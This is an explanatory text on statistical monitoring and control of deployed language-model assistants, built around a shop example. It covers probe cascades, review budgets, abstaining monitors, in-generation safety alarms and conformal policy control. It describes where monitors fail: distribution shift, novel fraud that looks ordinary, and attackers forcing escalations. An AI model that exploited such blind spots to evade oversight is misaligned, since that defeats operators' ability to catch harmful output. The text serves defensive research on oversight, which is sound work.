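For the conversation about tires, this value was close to 1. For a harmless medical report that the first probe classified correctly and the stronger model got wrong, it was −0.95. The correct answer is unknown in production, so the second probe has to estimate the value from the activations. With a limit of 35 percent on calls to Gemma-3-27B, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a system based on uncertainty.

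Pona and colleagues' method can also guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the share of calls stays within a limit. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the shop's insurance conversations do not. The second probe also learns from labeled examples, so it may fail on the same new contexts as the first.

The shop can reduce its dependence on learned features by recording simple facts about each conversation. Software can check whether a conversation includes a call to a tool that never appears in the reference, discusses a new product, or has more turns than any reference conversation. Conversations that meet any of these conditions would go to the stronger monitor whatever their score. These checks would still miss a new kind of fraud in an ordinary-looking refund request.

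### Working out a review budget

In the earlier labeling example, the shop had 100,000 conversations a month, 298 of them harmful. Suppose a review takes five minutes and staff have 250 hours a month, enough for 3,000 reviews.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Harmful per 100 reviewed | Hours to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 167 |
| Unflagged and unfamiliar | 3,000 | 68 | 2.3 | 250 |
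| Unflagged and familiar | 95,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 7,917 |

After reviewing every flagged conversation, staff have time to review 1,000 of the 3,000 unfamiliar ones. If they choose those 1,000 at random, they will find about 23 more harmful conversations, for a total of about 223.

A stronger monitor can make better use of the remaining time. Suppose it reads all 3,000 unfamiliar conversations and flags 80 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would then review 347 more conversations and find 54 more harmful ones, for a total of 254 harmful conversations found. They would still have time to check about 650 random conversations that neither monitor flagged. If the first monitor gave all the unfamiliar conversations confident low scores, a cascade based only on uncertainty would send none of them to the stronger monitor.

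The review budget can fall short when traffic changes. If insurance adds 12,000 harmless conversations to the unfamiliar group and the error rate stays the same, the stronger monitor will flag about 1,200 of them. Staff will then have about 3,550 conversations to review and time for only 3,000, even though there is no more harm than before.

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) found the same weakness in a monitor that requests labels when its inputs look unusual, tested on two prediction tasks that did not involve language models. Harmless shifts used many labels, because the labeling budget was set using the original data and nothing limited requests after the inputs changed. The monitor did detect harmful shifts quickly, even when labels were scarce. The best of three alternatives took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long on average.

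The shop therefore needs a rule for when the review queue is full. It could let the assistant keep answering insurance questions but hold any payment until someone has checked the conversation. Letting the overflow through without review would spare customers a wait, but it would remove protection when the monitor is least reliable.

### Stopping or abstaining

An abstaining system does not act when a check fails. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses this approach for an agent that schedules machine maintenance. A separate model predicts how many operating cycles an engine has left. That number can't rise, and it can fall by at most one in each cycle. If a new prediction breaks this rule by more than a calibrated margin, the system stops before the agent plans anything and passes the case to a person.

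On simulated engine data, this monitor cut a covert attacker's success rate at hiding failing engines from 15.1 percent to zero. It sent 2.7 percent of normal readings to a person, against a target of 5 percent. The shop could similarly hold any refund larger than the price of the order, because such a refund would be wrong whether the product is new or familiar.

Abstaining can affect later decisions. Arunkumar and colleagues leave rejected predictions out of the history used to judge the next ones, so the history can go out of date and cause further rejections. When they calibrated on separate readings, the monitor escalated 14 percent of normal readings on one dataset instead of the intended 5 percent. They therefore calibrate on complete engine histories, and a 5 percent target requires at least 19 of them. This works only if new histories are exchangeable with the old ones. They also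 point out that an attacker who can't change a decision may still force so many escalations that the agent becomes useless.

A monitor can also stop a language model partway through a reply. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version. After each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, another model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold λ, which is constant throughout the generation.

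As with whole conversations earlier, calibration gives each safe generation a single score, here its lowest. If k of n safe calibration generations would trigger an alarm, the method chooses the highest λ for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the allowed false alarm rate. With 199 safe generations and a limit of 5 percent, at most nine may trigger an alarm. This controls the false alarm rate only on average. For a guarantee at a chosen confidence level, a stricter version requires an upper confidence bound on the rate to be within the limit.

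Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of the e-valuator, a more complex monitor that trains a classifier for every step. It uses these classifiers to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed generation than in a successful one. The first form raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a limit based on Ville's inequality, as in the betting tests described earlier. The second sets the limit using additional successful generations.

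All the experiments monitored language model output. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, solved mathematics problems, and other tests used harmful replies and conversations. The single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within their limits, while the first form of the e-valuator exceeded its 5 and 10 percent limits for Mistral. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later. The single-threshold monitors raised correct alarms about halfway through on average, which would leave less bad output for a user to read.

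Detection depended heavily on which model supplied the scores. With a scorer trained on the same dataset, the monitors caught almost all harmful replies. They caught less than 80 percent with Llama Guard, which was not trained for this task, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. On the mathematics problems, replacing the scorer with Mistral's own token probabilities saved computation but cut detection from over 90 percent to about 50 percent at a false alarm limit near 30 percent.

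The method can also use unsafe calibration examples to limit missed harm instead of false alarms. A stricter limit on missed harm leads to more false alarms. Both guarantees require calibration data that is exchangeable with deployment data, so the shop's old conversations would give no guarantee for insurance conversations.

### Keeping a new assistant close to a trusted one

The shop can also limit how far a new assistant departs from one whose behavior it has checked. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, show how to choose that limit. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply in a given context. The method starts with a trusted policy whose rate of rule violations is known to be acceptable, and with records of its replies:

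1. For each reply, calculate how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the trusted one.
2. Cap the new policy's probability for each reply at β times the trusted policy's probability, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Estimate the violation rate of the capped policy by reweighting the trusted policy's records. Add an allowance that treats the next, unseen case as a violation.
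4. Start with a very low β, which nearly reproduces the trusted policy, and raise it step by step. Stop when the estimate first exceeds the limit, and use the last β that passed.
5. In use, draft a reply from the new policy. If its probability is above the cap, accept it only some of the time, and draft again after each rejection.

Suppose the shop's assistant can begin in three ways when a customer reports a damaged parcel:

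| First reply | Trusted assistant | New assistant | Capped, β = 2 | Capped, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | 70% | 50% | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| Pass to a person | 28% | 10% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Refund at once | 2% | 40% | 6.3% | 25.0% |

With β = 2, the cap on immediate refunds is 4 percent, which becomes 6.3 percent after rescaling. If half of all immediate refunds break the shop's rules and no other reply does, the violation rate is 1 percent for the trusted assistant, 20 percent for the new one and 3.1 percent for the capped one. If the probabilities are exact and the limit on the violation rate is 5 percent, the shop could raise β to about 3.3, and would then need an average of 1.5 drafts per reply.

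Raising β from a safe starting point is important because some estimates will be too low by chance. If the shop estimated the risk of many policies and chose the boldest one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one of those. Prinster and colleagues prove that their selected policy satisfies

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s

Here α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and s is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. If α is 5 percent, B is 1 and s is 0.02, the guarantee is 6.9 percent. The guarantee holds on average over contexts and calibration sets, so it doesn't limit the risk for a particular customer. The theorem also requires exact weights, which the researchers approximate because calculating them takes too long.

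The guarantee covers a change in the model's replies, but assumes that the distribution of contexts stays the same. The trusted assistant has no record on insurance, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee safe answers about insurance. The theorem also doesn't cover new contexts that different replies may create later in a conversation. Long replies can also have very large probability ratios, as in reweighting, and the method may then reject many drafts.

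The method sometimes improved performance. In tests that chose training examples for prediction models, it kept violations at the target of 20 percent and sometimes produced more accurate models than unrestricted selection. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem built to resemble biological design. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals became unusable. Some limits above 60 percent slightly improved the best results by reducing wasted attempts, but these limits were far looser than the shop would accept.

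### Updating a policy repeatedly

A guarantee that holds only on average allows some deployments to exceed the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting the chance of this each time a policy is updated from data it has collected. The method considers a fixed number of candidate policies, such as versions of the new policy at different temperatures, and keeps a trusted policy in reserve.

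The method first estimates each candidate's risk by reweighting all the earlier data. Exact weights would again take too long to calculate, so Guo and colleagues approximate them. They make a table of the probability that each policy gave to each recorded action, then repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights for the candidate.

The method then estimates a single safety margin for all candidates. It simulates random errors in the risk estimates, records the largest underestimate for any candidate, and repeats this many times. For 90 percent confidence, the margin is the 90th percentile of these largest underestimates. With a limit of 5 percent and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, a candidate with an estimated risk of 3.4 percent passes and one with 4.1 percent fails. If no candidate passes, the system uses the trusted policy.

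This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the chance of exceeding the limit approaches the chosen level as data accumulate and may be higher in early rounds. The method also assumes that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In the main experiments, it had lower risk than the comparison methods and met its confidence targets.

The experiments in the two papers differ in whether they involve language models and whether the policy learns from data it has collected:

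| Experiment | Language model | Policy learns from its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering false claims from medical answers (both papers) | Yes | No |
| Refusing questions in a safety test (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Designing artificial sequences (Prinster and colleagues) | Yes, but not for conversation | Yes |
| Selecting training examples (Prinster and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Diagnosing breast cancer and choosing investments (Guo and colleagues) | No | Yes |

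The medical test in both papers adjusts a confidence threshold for claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and leaves the model unchanged. In the safety test, Guo and colleagues used a fixed series of fine-tuned models. Each model could refuse questions, with a limit of 10 percent on errors among those it answered. The models changed between rounds, but their earlier answers did not influence the changes. A team that retrains its assistant on each month's conversations lets earlier answers influence later models, so it would need to test the method under those conditions before relying on it.
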